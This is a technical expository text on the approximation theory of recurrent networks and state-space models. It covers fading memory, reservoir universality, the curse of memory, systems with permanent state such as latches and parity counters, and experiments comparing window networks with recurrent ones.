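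The approximating system lacks the echo state property, which requires every infinite input history to allow exactly one state history in the permitted set. A contracting system on a bounded set of states has the property, because any two state histories under the same input have had unlimited time to converge. The running total lacks it, because any constant is a possible state history when the input is always zero.

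Yasumoto and Tanaka (2025), in *Universality of reservoir systems with recurrent neural networks*, show that approximating the update uniformly does not guarantee a unique state history. Their example has two updates with nearly equal values but very different slopes. Gonon, Martínez-Peña and Ortega (2025), in *Feedback-Driven Recurrent Quantum Neural Network Universality*, solve this problem by approximating both the update and its derivatives. If the target contracts by a factor λ and the derivatives are accurate enough, the network contracts too.

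Their networks run on quantum circuits, which produce each component of the new state from measurement probabilities. Mathematically, each component is an average of n cosines of weighted sums of the old state and the input, so the update has the form of a feedforward network with one hidden layer. For a target with N state components that contracts by λ and satisfies a Barron-type condition, the error at all times is at most

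√N · C/((1−λ)√n),

where C depends on the target. This holds once n exceeds N²C²/(1−λ)², which ensures that the network contracts. The power of n is the same in every dimension, though C can grow with the dimension.

If N = 1 and C = 1, an accuracy of 0.01 requires a million cosines when λ = 0.9 and 100 million when λ = 0.99. For n cosines, the number of qubits is log₂(2n), rounded up, so it increases only from 21 to 28, but the number of circuit parameters grows in proportion to n. The formula assumes exact probabilities, which a real device has to estimate by running the circuit repeatedly.

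### Must a universal family have fading memory?

A family of networks is universal for a class of maps if, for every map in the class and every ε > 0, some network in the family stays within ε of it. Researchers in reservoir computing usually take the class to be all causal, time-invariant maps with fading memory on bounded discrete-time inputs. Grigoryeva and Ortega proved in 2018 that echo state networks are universal for this class. They used what they call internal approximation, deriving the accuracy of the input-output map from the accuracy of the state update.

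The members of a universal family need not have fading memory. The update with the sine term is a good approximation even though it can retain a trace of a pulse forever. But the tolerance limits an approximator's memory. If windowing the input changes the target's output by at most ε, then it changes the output of any approximator within ε of the target by at most 3ε, by the same argument that showed approximately finite memory to be necessary. Any permanent trace in the approximators must therefore shrink to zero with ε.

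Conversely, a family can be universal even if every member has fading memory. Networks that store a window of recent inputs are one example. Gonon and Ortega proved in 2021 that a family consisting entirely of echo state networks with fading memory can also be universal.

Gonon and colleagues use a similar construction for quantum networks. They divide the state into K blocks. The last block reads only the input, and every other block also reads the blocks after it. The starting state therefore has no effect after K steps, whether or not the update contracts. With a linear readout, these networks can approximate every map with fading memory, but this more general theorem gives no error rate. Earlier universality proofs for quantum reservoirs needed polynomial readouts, whereas most experiments use linear ones.

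### One reservoir for many targets

In reservoir computing, engineers fix the internal weights and train only the readout. Many universality theorems do not describe this practice because they allow a different reservoir for each target. Yasumoto and Tanaka call such results weak universality. In strong universality, one reservoir works for a whole class of targets, and only the linear readout changes. The size needed for a given accuracy may still vary from target to target. They prove a stronger result, that for every ε a single recurrent reservoir can approximate every target in the class to within ε. The targets are contracting systems whose updates satisfy a Barron-type condition.

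The proof uses a finite collection of networks such that every target is close to at least one of them. The networks all run in parallel, and the readout gives weight only to one that is close to the target.

Suppose, for example, that the targets are all the leaky averages with λ between 0 and 0.9, and the inputs lie between −1 and 1. Changing λ by δ changes one update by at most 2δ, so it changes the output by at most 2δ/(1−0.9) = 20δ. A reservoir of 900 leaky averages, with values of λ spaced 0.001 apart, contains one within 0.0005 of each target's λ, so it approximates every target to within 0.01. If λ can be as large as 0.99, the same method requires 9,900 leaky averages for the same accuracy. If the targets include every λ below 1, this argument doesn't give a finite number.

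Yasumoto and Tanaka acknowledge that the construction produces impractically large reservoirs. Other researchers study randomly generated reservoirs, which are closer to those used in practice, and prove bounds that hold with high probability or on average.

### State-space layers

Many recent sequence models keep nonlinear functions out of the feedback loop. A state-space layer updates its state by a linear rule, h(t+1) = Wh(t) + Uu(t+1), and nonlinear functions act only between layers. Because the recurrence is linear, a computer can process many time steps in parallel.

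*State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory* (Wang and Xue, 2023) proves that five state-space layers can approximate any bounded, causal, continuous map on sequences of a fixed length T. The construction uses the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem, which builds any continuous function of several variables from sums and functions of one variable. Two layers approximate the inner functions, one forms weighted sums over time, and two approximate the outer functions. The number of units grows in proportion to T. For time-invariant maps, a second construction, based on Volterra series, uses a number of units that does not explicitly depend on T, though the theorem still covers only finite sequences.

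An approximation result that holds for all time follows from the earlier theorem on window networks, because one linear recurrent layer can store the window and a feedforward network can then take the window as input. Boyd and Chua's filter banks have the same structure in continuous time. In both cases, the errors of the nonlinear part never enter the feedback loop.

Wang and Xue also study how fast the memory of these models decays. They apply an input that switches from 0 to 1 at time zero and measure how fast the output is still changing at time t. For a linear system, this speed is the size of the weight on inputs from t ago. They prove that the speed falls exponentially in every stable multi-layer model whose activation functions are Lipschitz, and models with random weights behaved this way in their experiments. The result applies to each network separately, so a sequence of larger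 and larger networks can still approximate a target whose memory decays more slowly.

### The curse of memory

Li, E and colleagues (2020), in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, ask how large such networks must be in the linear case. Their inputs are continuous signals that tend to zero in the distant past and future. The target is linear, continuous, causal and time-invariant. It must also be regular, which means that if a bounded sequence of inputs tends to zero at almost every time, so do the outputs. This excludes a pure delay such as y(t) = u(t−1), whose output depends on the input at a single instant. Every target in the class has the form

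y(t) = ∫₀^∞ ρ(s)u(t−s) ds, with ∫|ρ(s)| ds finite.

The approximators are linear recurrent networks dh/dt = Wh + Uu, y = c·h, where all eigenvalues of W have negative real parts. Such a network weights the input from time s ago by ρ̂(s) = c·e^(Ws)U, a combination of decaying exponentials that may also oscillate. If the target weights that input by ρ(s), the largest error at any time, for inputs of size at most 1, is ∫|ρ(s) − ρ̂(s)| ds. Li and colleagues prove that suitable networks make this error arbitrarily small for every target in the class, including some whose memory decays slowly, such as the one with ρ(s) = 1/(1+s)².

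Li and colleagues bound the approximation error for targets whose memory decays exponentially. Let y(t) be the response to an input that switches from 0 to 1 at time zero. Suppose its first α + 1 derivatives decay faster than e^(−βt), and the k-th derivative never exceeds γβ^k e^(−βt) in size. Then a network with m units can achieve an error of at most C(α)γ/(βm^α), where C(α) depends only on α. The smoother the response, the larger α can be and the faster the error falls as m grows. If memory decays as a power law, no positive β satisfies the condition, so this bound does not apply. They conclude that the number of units needed can grow exponentially as the target's memory gets longer, which they call the curse of memory.

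The rate is an upper bound on the error, so it does not show that every target with a long memory is expensive. Consider the family

ρ(s) = ω/(1+s)^(1+ω), with ω > 0.

The total weight on inputs older than T is (1+T)^(−ω). For an accuracy of 0.01, a window must cover 99 units of time when ω = 1 and about 10²⁰ when ω = 0.1. However, ρ is also an average of exponentials:

ρ(s) = (ω/Γ(1+ω)) ∫₀^∞ r^ω e^(−r) e^(−rs) dr,

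where Γ is the gamma function. Replacing the integral with a sum over rates r that are powers of e gives a linear recurrent network with one unit per rate. Eight units are enough for an accuracy of 0.01 when ω = 1, and 50 when ω = 0.1, with rates from e^(−48) to e. In this family, the required window grows exponentially in 1/ω, but the number of units grows only about in proportion to it. Recurrence has a large advantage over a window here because one slow unit can summarise an extremely long stretch of the past.

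### What stable approximation implies

The 50-unit network is very sensitive to its weights. Its slowest unit decays at a rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹, so lowering that rate by 10⁻²⁰ makes the unit grow without limit. As the tolerance shrinks, the slowest rate has to approach zero. This suggests asking which targets networks can approximate without such sensitivity.

Wang and Xue describe the curse of memory as a rule that linear recurrent networks can approximate a target only if its memory decays exponentially. As worded, this contradicts the theorem of Li and colleagues, which also covers slower decay such as ρ(s) = 1/(1+s)². The rule is true if the approximation must also hold under small changes in the weights.

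In the linear case, the proof is short. Suppose a sequence of networks converges to a target with weighting ρ, and let β₀ > 0. Replacing each W by W + β₀I, where I is the identity matrix, multiplies the network's weighting ρ̂(s) by e^(β₀s). If the altered networks all remain stable, and their outputs stay below a common bound M for inputs of size at most 1, then ∫|ρ̂(s)|e^(β₀s) ds ≤ M for every network. The target's weighting satisfies the same inequality, so its total weight on inputs older than T is at most Me^(−β₀T). The target's memory therefore decays exponentially, and its length grows only in proportion to log(1/ε).

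Approximation theorists call this an inverse or Bernstein-type theorem, because it shows that a target must have some property if a family of models can approximate it well. Wang and Li extended the result to nonlinear recurrent networks. They consider bounded, continuous, causal, regular and time-invariant targets, and measure memory by the response to an input that switches on and stays constant. If standard recurrent networks can approximate such a target stably, its memory must decay exponentially.

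This does not contradict the universality theorems, because in those theorems the networks may become more and more sensitive to their weights as the tolerance shrinks. It also does not apply to networks that store a window in a chain of units, if only a few weights can change, and only slightly. But a general change to W can create feedback loops in such a chain, and longer chains are more sensitive to these loops.

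### Recovering a hidden state from observations

In the simulation theorem, the network copies the target's update rule. Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, show that this is unnecessary when the task is to work out a system's current state from measurements. The physical system is dx/dt = f(x), without an external input, and the network receives an observation o = h(x). It has the form

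dz/dt = κg(z, o), x̂ = γ(z),

where g contracts, the gain κ sets the speed of the network, and a feedforward decoder γ produces the estimate.

Here, the network approximates the map from observations to the current state. This map can have a short memory even if the physical system does not. For example, a frictionless oscillator's starting state affects its motion forever, but its recent positions are enough to determine its current position and velocity. The contraction condition therefore applies to the network, not to the physical system.

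Andrieu and colleagues assume that the physical state x stays in a compact set and that the observation o and its first ℓ time derivatives determine x in a stable way. With p observed quantities, the network needs at least p(ℓ+1) state components and must satisfy a rank condition, which ensures that it retains the information in these derivatives. It must also respond differently to different observations. For a large enough κ, the network's state then approaches a function T(x) at the rate e^(−κt). T has an inverse, which the decoder must approximate.

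A pair of leaky units illustrates how the network recovers a derivative. Let dz₁/dt = κ(−z₁ + o) and dz₂/dt = κ(−2z₂ + o). Once the starting state has faded and κ is large,

z₁ ≈ o − o′/κ and 2z₂ ≈ o − o′/(2κ),

where o′ is the derivative of o. Thus o′ ≈ 2κ(2z₂ − z₁). For the frictionless oscillator, this gives the velocity. But the factor κ also amplifies any error in z₁ and z₂.

In general, the inverse can amplify errors by a factor proportional to κ^ℓ. With an exact decoder, the estimation error is at most a constant times κ^ℓ e^(−κt), so the exponential eventually wins and a larger gain makes the estimate converge faster. With noisy observations, a remaining error of order κ^ℓ times the noise may persist. A larger gain can also require a larger decoder. For a network with m state components and a tolerance of ε, the bound on the number of decoder weights is proportional to

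(κ^ℓ/ε)^m log(κ^ℓ/ε).

When ℓ = 3 and m = 4, doubling κ raises the noise bound eightfold and the bound on the decoder's size more than 4,000-fold.

Earlier theory guaranteed such estimators for linear networks and for nonlinear networks whose state components do not interact. Andrieu and colleagues allow the components to interact, as they do in most recurrent networks. Since g need not approximate the physical system, only the decoder has an approximation error, and this error does not feed back into the state. They also prove that the ordinary discrete-time update z(t+1) = z(t) + δκg(z(t), o(t)) can reach any accuracy with an exact decoder if the time step δ is small enough. These theorems establish that suitable weights exist but do not provide a training method for finding them.

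The predicted trade-off appeared in a simulated oscillator with an unknown constant parameter. The researchers trained networks with six values of the gain κ between 0.5 and 20 and decoders between 32 and 4,096 units wide. At every width, the error fell as κ increased to about 2, then rose. Larger gains still made the estimates settle faster.

They also trained networks to correct a mobile robot's estimate of its position, using 18 hours of data from 27 kilometres of travel. One was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common recurrent network, with no constraint that forced it to contract. After training, copies of the GRU with different starting states still converged when they received the same inputs. A version designed to contract was more accurate and varied less over five training runs.

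## What happens when the system never forgets?

Some systems can store information indefinitely. A light switch stays where someone left it, and a computer's memory cell holds a bit until another signal changes it. For systems like these, the conclusion of the theorem on window networks is false, and enlarging the network or lengthening the window does not help.

### One pulse with a permanent effect

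One example is a latch that receives −1, 0 or 1 at each step and outputs the most recent nonzero input, or 0 if there has not been one yet. A single pulse of 1 or −1 therefore sets the output to that value forever. The latch is causal and time-invariant. It also meets the theorem's continuity condition, because only finitely many input sequences exist up to any time t, and every function on a finite set is continuous.

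Let u be a pulse of 1 at time 0 followed by zeros, and let v be the same signal with a pulse of −1. Let G be any approximator with approximately finite memory. For each η > 0 there is a window length m such that windowing changes G's output by at most η. After time m the pulse has left the window, so both windowed inputs are the zero signal. G's outputs for u and v are therefore each within η of its output for the zero signal, and within 2η of each other. The correct outputs, 1 and −1, are 2 apart, so at least one of the two errors is 1 − η or more. Since η can be as small as we like, the largest error of G is at least 1.

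A system that always outputs 0 also has a largest error of 1. So no approximator with approximately finite memory, however large, does better on the latch than a system that ignores its input. The peak-hold map fails for the same reason.

The latch is a problem only because pulses can be arbitrarily rare. If every stretch of 50 steps contains a pulse, then a window of 50 inputs always contains the most recent one, and the memory length is at most 49. *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems* (2025) proves that state-space systems have fading memory for generic inputs, whatever their design. The guarantee still doesn't cover the latch, because it requires one window length for all inputs, and the latch's window must reach back to the last pulse, however long ago it came.

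### The parity counter and the running total

A parity counter receives 0 or 1 at each step and outputs 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. If the input is a 1 at time 0 followed by zeros, the output stays at 1 forever, whereas an input of all zeros keeps it at 0. An approximator with approximately finite memory eventually gives nearly the same output for both inputs, so its largest error is at least 1/2.

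Frequent pulses do not erase the effect of early inputs on a parity counter. Changing the first input from 0 to 1 flips every later output, whatever the other inputs are. A new pulse puts two copies of the latch into the same state, whatever their earlier states, but two parity counters that start in different states and receive the same inputs always stay in different states.

Over a finite horizon, a window network can compute parity exactly. For 100 steps, it can add up the last 100 inputs to get a count S and then compute

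ReLU(S) − 2 ReLU(S−1) + 2 ReLU(S−2) − … − 2 ReLU(S−99).

This function zigzags between 0 at even values of S and 1 at odd ones, so 100 units are enough. At the next step the first input leaves the window, and the output may be wrong.

The running total, z(t) = z(t−1) + u(t), can grow without limit. A continuous approximator with approximately finite memory has bounded output on bounded inputs, because its output is always close to a continuous function on a cube. Its error on a constant input of 1 therefore grows without limit. Restricting the inputs so that the total stays between −1 and 1 makes the error finite, but the largest error is still at least 1, as for the latch, because a single pulse of 1 or −1 sets the total permanently.

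The running total also has good approximations over a finite horizon. For inputs between −1 and 1, the leaky sum z(t) = λz(t−1) + u(t) with λ = 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁶ stays within 0.01 of the total for the first 100 steps. After a million steps with a constant input of 1, the leaky sum is only about 430,000, while the total is 1,000,000.

### Recurrent networks that store a bit

These lower bounds apply to approximators that forget. A recurrent network need not forget, and a very small one can implement the latch exactly:

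x(t+1) = clip(2x(t) + 4u(t)), x(0) = 0,

where clip replaces values above 1 with 1 and values below −1 with −1. Two ReLUs are enough, because clip(z) = ReLU(z+1) − ReLU(z−1) − 1. The state equals the latch's output, one step later.

The network also tolerates an error of up to 1/4 in every input. If the state is 1 and no pulse arrives, then 2x + 4u is at least 2 − 1 = 1, so the state stays exactly at 1. If the state is −1 and a pulse of 1 arrives, then 2x + 4u is at least −2 + 3 = 1, so the state switches correctly. Only the initial state of 0 is sensitive to noise, because the factor of 2 amplifies it. If the inputs have no errors, any weight between 1 and 3 works in place of the 2.

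For the parity counter, the update x(t+1) = |x(t) − u(t)| is exact and also needs only two ReLUs. An error in the state would persist, but a further layer can remove it by sending values below 1/4 to 0 and values above 3/4 to 1. The running total needs only one linear unit, but its feedback weight must be exactly 1. At 0.999, the effect of old inputs gradually fades, and at 1.001 it grows exponentially.

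So recurrent networks can still model some systems that lack approximately finite memory. Hanson and Raginsky call recurrent models "strictly more expressive" than models with finite memory. They also describe the two as equivalent in approximation power, but that statement assumes the recurrent model is incrementally stable, which the latch is not. Ságodi and Park cite many proofs that recurrent networks can simulate finite automata, such as the latch and the parity counter, and even Turing machines. They treat this as a separate question from approximation because it concerns symbolic computation rather than how closely one trajectory follows another.

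### Which systems fall outside the guarantee?

Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits*, describe circuits with fading memory as a very wide class that excludes "truly nonlinear behavior". This behaviour takes four main forms.

| Kind of system | Example | What an early input can determine for ever | Distance between two copies under the same input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several stable states | Latch | Which state the system occupies | Can stay at the distance between two stable states |
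| Sustained oscillation | Clock that starts when a pulse arrives | The phase | Settles into a constant phase difference |
| Continuous attractor | Running total | A position among infinitely many resting states | Never changes |
| Chaos | x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) on a circle of length 1 | The whole later trajectory | Grows until it is as large as the circle allows |

The system in every row lacks both approximately finite memory and incremental stability. According to Bainier and colleagues, if a system has fading memory, two outputs converge whenever their inputs converge, even from different starting states. One pair of experiments in which the inputs converge but the outputs do not therefore rules out fading memory. A periodic input provides another test, since the output of a system with fading memory must eventually settle into the same period. The parity counter fails this test because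 a constant input of 1 makes its output alternate between 1 and 0.

Suppose a pulse starts the clock, whose output then swings between −1 and 1. A window network's output is constant after the pulse leaves the window, so its largest error is at least 1. If the clock instead runs regardless of the input, it violates the assumption of time invariance, and the network may only need the time as an extra input.

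A system with several stable states can still qualify if the inputs are too weak to switch it. Take the double-well system

dx/dt = x − x³ + u, y = x − 1,

which has stable states at −1 and 1 when u = 0, and let it start at 1. If u stays between −0.3 and 0.3, then x stays between about 0.786 and 1.125. In this range, the distance between two trajectories shrinks at least as fast as e^(−0.85t), and a window of 3.6 time units keeps the error below 0.01. But an input below about −0.385 for long enough pushes the state into the other well, where it remains after the input returns to zero. The outputs 0 and −2 are then both possible long after the inputs have become identical, so the largest error is at least 1. Ságodi and Park say that a bistable system has no fading memory, but for a driven system with a fixed starting state this depends on the strength of the inputs.

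Chaos is harder to handle, even over a finite horizon. In the example on the circle, each step doubles a small difference, so an input error of 10⁻⁹ grows to about half the circle after 29 steps. The output at each time is still a continuous function of the inputs, but its sensitivity to them grows exponentially with time. Long-term forecasts of such systems therefore often aim to predict something other than a single trajectory. *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) studies forecasts of densities, which describe how often a system visits each region of its state space.

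### Approximation from most starting states

Ságodi and Park proved theorems in which the approximation holds for all time, covering systems with several stable states, oscillations and some continuous attractors. Their systems have no input and follow dx/dt = f(x), with x in a bounded region that trajectories never leave. The approximator is a neural ODE, dx/dt = f̂(x), in which a feedforward network computes the rate of change f̂. It uses the same state variables as the original system, whereas a standard recurrent network may need many extra ones.

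They identify three ways in which a small error in f̂ can cause a large error later:

- **Wrong basin.** The basin of a stable state is the set of starting points that lead to it. If the boundary between two basins moves slightly, starting points near it end up in the wrong stable state.
- **Phase drift.** If the network's oscillation takes 0.1% too long, it is half a cycle out of step after 500 cycles.
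- **Broken continuum.** A small error in f̂ usually turns a continuous line of resting states into a few isolated ones, and the state drifts towards one of them.

The first error is unavoidable for some starting points, so Ságodi and Park use a weaker definition of approximation. Two systems are ε-δ close if their trajectories from the same starting point stay within ε of each other for all time, except for a set of starting points that occupies less than a fraction δ of the region's volume. For starting points in that set, the error can be as large as the region allows.

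#### Stable states

The first theorem covers Morse-Smale systems whose only long-run behaviour is to approach a fixed point. These systems have finitely many fixed points, and near each one trajectories approach or leave exponentially fast. A further condition rules out connections between fixed points that a small change could break. The motion must also point strictly inwards at the edge of the region.

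**Fixed-point theorem.** For every such system and all ε, δ > 0, some neural ODE is ε-δ close to it over infinite time.

The network must approximate both f and its derivatives. A theorem of Palis and Smale then guarantees that the neural ODE has the same arrangement of fixed points and basins as the target, only slightly deformed. The boundaries between basins have zero volume, so the starting points that change basin lie in a thin layer whose volume shrinks as the error in f̂ decreases. Outside this layer, each trajectory reaches the neighbourhood of a stable state within a bounded time. Old errors then decay exponentially, as they do everywhere in a contracting system.

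Their example is the double well without an input, dx/dt = x − x³, with x between −2 and 2. The boundary between its basins is at 0. They perturb it by subtracting ν cos(2x) from dx/dt. With ν = 0.15, the stable states move by only about 0.03, but the boundary moves to about 0.147. A trajectory that starts at 0.1 therefore approaches −0.97 instead of 1. About 3.7% of starting points change basin.

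The exceptional set has to be wider than this strip. A perturbed trajectory that starts just to the right of 0.147 eventually reaches the correct well, but it leaves the boundary so slowly that the true trajectory reaches the well first. In the meantime, the error can exceed 0.8.

The theorem's explicit error bound can be extremely loose. A trajectory that starts at least 0.1 from the boundary can take 3.4 time units to come within 0.05 of a stable state. Over that time, the bound uses Grönwall's inequality with a Lipschitz constant of 11, which multiplies the error in f̂ by about 10¹⁵. For small errors, the true factor is less than 4.

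Ságodi and Park also bound the average error over time and starting points. If D is the diameter of the region, the mean squared error is at most ε² + δD². With ε = δ = 0.01 and D = 4, the bound is 0.0001 + 0.16, so nearly all of it comes from the exceptional set. The converse is false, because a model can have a low average error and still have the wrong stable states or cycles.

#### Oscillations

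When a system has stable cycles, even a close approximation f̂ of f eventually falls out of step with the target if their periods differ at all. Ságodi and Park correct this by adjusting the network's speed. If the network's cycle takes 1.001 times as long as the target's, multiplying f̂ by 1.001 makes the periods equal without changing the path. For several cycles, the proof uses a separate correction near each one. With the periods equal, the phase difference that builds up while a trajectory approaches its cycle stays constant, and a sufficiently accurate f̂ makes it small.

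This guarantee is fragile because almost any change to the weights alters the period and restarts the drift. Ságodi and Park conclude that gradient-based training is unlikely to achieve it, since training always leaves some error in the period. They suggest giving the period its own parameter, separate from the shape of the cycle. Systems that only approach fixed points don't need such exact adjustment.

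#### Continuous attractors

For a continuous attractor, the proof replaces the continuum with a fine grid of stable states. Suppose every point between 0 and 1 is a resting state of the original system. A network with 100 stable states, spaced 0.01 apart, eventually moves each stored value to a grid point at most 0.005 away. The network therefore keeps the value to about two decimal places forever, while the original system keeps it exactly.

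The theorem requires the attractor to be normally hyperbolic, which means the state returns to it exponentially fast compared with any convergence or divergence along it. The attractor can also be a continuous family of cycles if they all have the same period. Otherwise the state may settle on a neighbouring cycle with a slightly different period, and the phase error grows again.

#### Why inputs and chaos remain outside

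These results do not extend directly to systems with inputs, and Ságodi and Park leave that case open. A running total accumulates even a very weak constant input, but a network with a grid of 100 stable states can remain at one of them if the input is too weak to push it to the next. Inputs can also bring many starting points close to a basin boundary, so a small exceptional set at the start does not guarantee that the approximation will stay accurate for most starting points.

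The theorems don't cover chaotic systems, even structurally stable ones, because a small error in f̂ still makes individual trajectories separate exponentially. Ságodi and Park suggest comparing long-run properties instead, such as the shape of the attractor or the rates at which nearby trajectories separate.

### Memory inside a neural delay equation

Another group of results relates universal approximation to a kind of memory that does not involve past inputs. In *The Influence of the Memory Capacity of Neural DDEs*, Kuehn and Kuntz (2026) study networks in which the rate of change of the state y can depend on the values of y during the last τ units of time. A linear layer converts one fixed input vector x into the starting state, the equation runs until time T without further input, and another linear layer computes the output from y(T). Time represents depth in the network, and τ corresponds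 to the length of the longest connection between layers.

A one-dimensional example shows what the delay adds. The equation

dy/dt = −2y(t−1), with y = x up to time 0,

has the solution y(t) = (1 − 2t)x for t between 0 and 1. It therefore turns every x into −x at time 1, and all the trajectories cross at time 1/2. Trajectories of an ordinary differential equation in one dimension cannot cross, so without a delay the equation preserves the order of its starting points. Linear layers can reverse this order, but they cannot produce a function that rises and then falls.

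Kuehn and Kuntz call the product Kτ the memory capacity, where τ is the delay and K is the Lipschitz constant of the rate of change with respect to the recent states. They assume that y has no more components than x, and that the weights and rate of change satisfy fixed bounds. They prove that when τ is below a threshold, the networks cannot approximate every function with a given Lipschitz constant, however small that constant is. The threshold depends on K and always keeps Kτ below 1/e ≈ 0.37. Below the threshold, all solutions quickly approach those of an ordinary differential equation, so the restriction on crossing applies again.

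In the other direction, let w and w̃ be the sizes of the weights in the two linear layers. If y has at least as many components as both x and the output, a network can represent any function with Lipschitz constant L exactly on a bounded region when

Kτ ≥ 2(1 + L/(w w̃)).

With L = w = w̃ = 1, this requires a memory capacity of 4. The example that reverses the sign needs only 2, so the condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The behavior between the two thresholds is an open question.

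With fixed bounds on K and the weights, every network in the class has a Lipschitz constant of at most w w̃ e^(KT), so the class cannot approximate all continuous functions, whatever the delay. Small and large delays differ only when one fixes the Lipschitz constant of the targets, as Kuehn and Kuntz do. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the negative result as a failure of universal approximation at small Kτ, which does not distinguish small delays from large ones.

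Universal approximation also depends on the number of components in the state y. If y has fewer components than x or the output, universal approximation fails for every delay. If y has at least as many components as x and the output combined, no delay is necessary, because some components can store x while others build up the output. Exact representation then requires only KT ≥ L/(w w̃).

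## What do the theorems say about trained networks?

A neural network can replace a system only if an accurate network exists, it is small enough to use, training finds it, and it stays accurate on inputs outside the training data. The theorem on window networks proves that an accurate network exists for every system that meets the theorem's assumptions. It also bounds the network's size, but very loosely. For the leaky average, the bound is about 10^118 layers, although 44 weights are enough. The theorem guarantees nothing about the network that training produces.

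Boyd and Chua called it "a harder question" whether a reasonably small approximator would do. They had no general procedure for finding one from measurements, but thought an adaptive scheme might work in practice. Gradient descent is now the usual scheme, and it can fail even when the solution is simple. Miller and Hardt give the example of a network h(t) = a·h(t−1) + u(t) that should reproduce a constant input of 1. The exact solution is a = 0. If training starts at a = 2 and the loss is half the squared error after ten steps, the gradient is about 4.2 million. With step size 1, the first update changes a to about −4.2 million, and later updates are larger still.

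### Experiments in which a window was enough

In 2018 most engineers regarded recurrent networks as the default for sequences. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, compared them with a window network on eleven tasks that researchers had often used to evaluate recurrent networks. Each layer of the window network takes inputs at regular intervals, and the interval doubles from one block of layers to the next, so the window grows exponentially with depth. With filters of length 3 and two layers per block, eight blocks reach back 1,020 steps. They compared networks of about the same size and tuned the recurrent ones by grid search.

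The window network performed best on nine of the eleven tasks. Six of the results are below. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between. Lower values are better for every measure except accuracy.

| Task | Measure | LSTM | GRU | Window network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a handwritten digit, read pixel by pixel | Accuracy (%) | 87.2 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
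| Add two marked numbers in a list of 600 | Loss | 0.164 | 0.000053 | 0.000058 |
| Repeat ten digits about 1,000 steps later | Loss | 0.0204 | 0.0197 | 0.000035 |
| Predict folk tunes | Loss | 3.29 | 3.46 | 3.07 |
| Predict the next word (Penn Treebank) | Perplexity | 78.93 | 92.48 | 88.68 |
| Predict the next character (Penn Treebank) | Bits per character | 1.36 | 1.37 | 1.31 |

On the copying task, tested separately with smaller networks, the window network recalled every digit at every delay tested. The LSTM's accuracy fell below 20% before the delay reached 50 steps, and the GRU's did so before 200 steps. A recurrent network can in principle hold ten digits for as long as necessary, so the LSTM and GRU failed because of how they were trained, not because of a limit on what they can represent.

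However, the copying task needs only finite memory, because each digit has to reappear after a fixed delay. A long enough window can therefore represent the task exactly, and Bai and colleagues chose the depth and filter length to cover the context that each task needed. Their results are good evidence that window networks are easier to train when a known window is sufficient, but they don't show what happens when no window is long enough.

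Miller and Hardt proved that a truncated network can replace a recurrent network that contracts, so they asked how much accuracy a network loses when training forces it to contract. They first tuned ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs without constraints. They then retrained them with the same settings, but after every weight update they moved the weights back into a range that guarantees contraction (over a block of steps, for the LSTM).

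| Task | Measure | Simple network, free | Simple network, contracting | LSTM, free | LSTM, contracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict Bach chorales | Loss | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Label words in airline queries | F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predict the next word (Wikitext-2) | Perplexity | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predict the next character (Penn Treebank) | Bits per character | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

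Requiring contraction barely reduced performance, except for LSTMs on language. Language might need a longer memory than a contracting network has, but the constraint on the LSTM was also much stricter than necessary, which could explain the drop instead. To separate the two explanations, Miller and Hardt searched the unconstrained LSTMs for pairs of states that real text would drive apart. Over blocks of about 80 characters or 100 words, even the worst pairs they found moved closer together. Truncating the unconstrained networks also reduced performance only slightly once the window was moderately long.

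They conjectured that feedforward networks can always approximate the recurrent networks that people train in practice. I think the evidence supports a narrower claim, that single-layer networks trained with plain gradient descent on these four tasks used little distant input. Either the tasks did not require it or the networks did not learn to use it.

### Tasks that need a permanent state

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) tested networks on tasks for which no window is long enough. They gave the networks a sequence of operations, such as rearrangements of five objects, and asked for the combined result after every step. An early operation affects every later answer, as in the parity counter. For each sequence length, they recorded the smallest number of layers with which a network got more than 90% of test sequences right.

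Merrill and colleagues found that one layer of an ordinary recurrent network was enough at every sequence length they tried. When the order of operations mattered, transformers, which have no recurrent state, and the state-space models S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. Theory predicts this for rearrangements of five objects, assuming a widely held conjecture about the limits of parallel computation. But they also needed extra layers for an easier set of operations, for which the theory does not rule out a solution of fixed depth. The researchers could not tell whether the models were unable to represent such a solution or only failed to learn one.

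S4 and Mamba are recurrent, so feedback alone does not guarantee a usable permanent state. What they can store depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix that updates the state. In Mamba this matrix is diagonal, so each component of the state follows

h(t) = a(u)h(t−1) + b(u),

where the input u sets both a and b, and a is the eigenvalue. If |a| stays below some number less than 1 for every input, the component contracts and old inputs fade. Permanent storage needs an eigenvalue of size 1 for at least some inputs.

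The sign of the eigenvalues also matters. Mamba's eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, which is enough for the latch but not for parity. The latch sets a to 0 when a pulse arrives, which erases the old value, and to 1 otherwise, which keeps it. Parity alternates during a long run of ones, but a component with a between 0 and 1 settles down or grows steadily. Setting a = −1 and b = 1 gives the update h → 1 − h, which alternates.

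*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proved that diagonal models with non-negative eigenvalues cannot compute parity. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to general matrices. To compute parity at finite precision for sequences of any length, a model must have at least one layer with an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. Counting modulo 3 requires non-real eigenvalues because the state must cycle through three positions, like a rotation by 120°. In deeper layers, these eigenvalues can come from a product of several update matrices.

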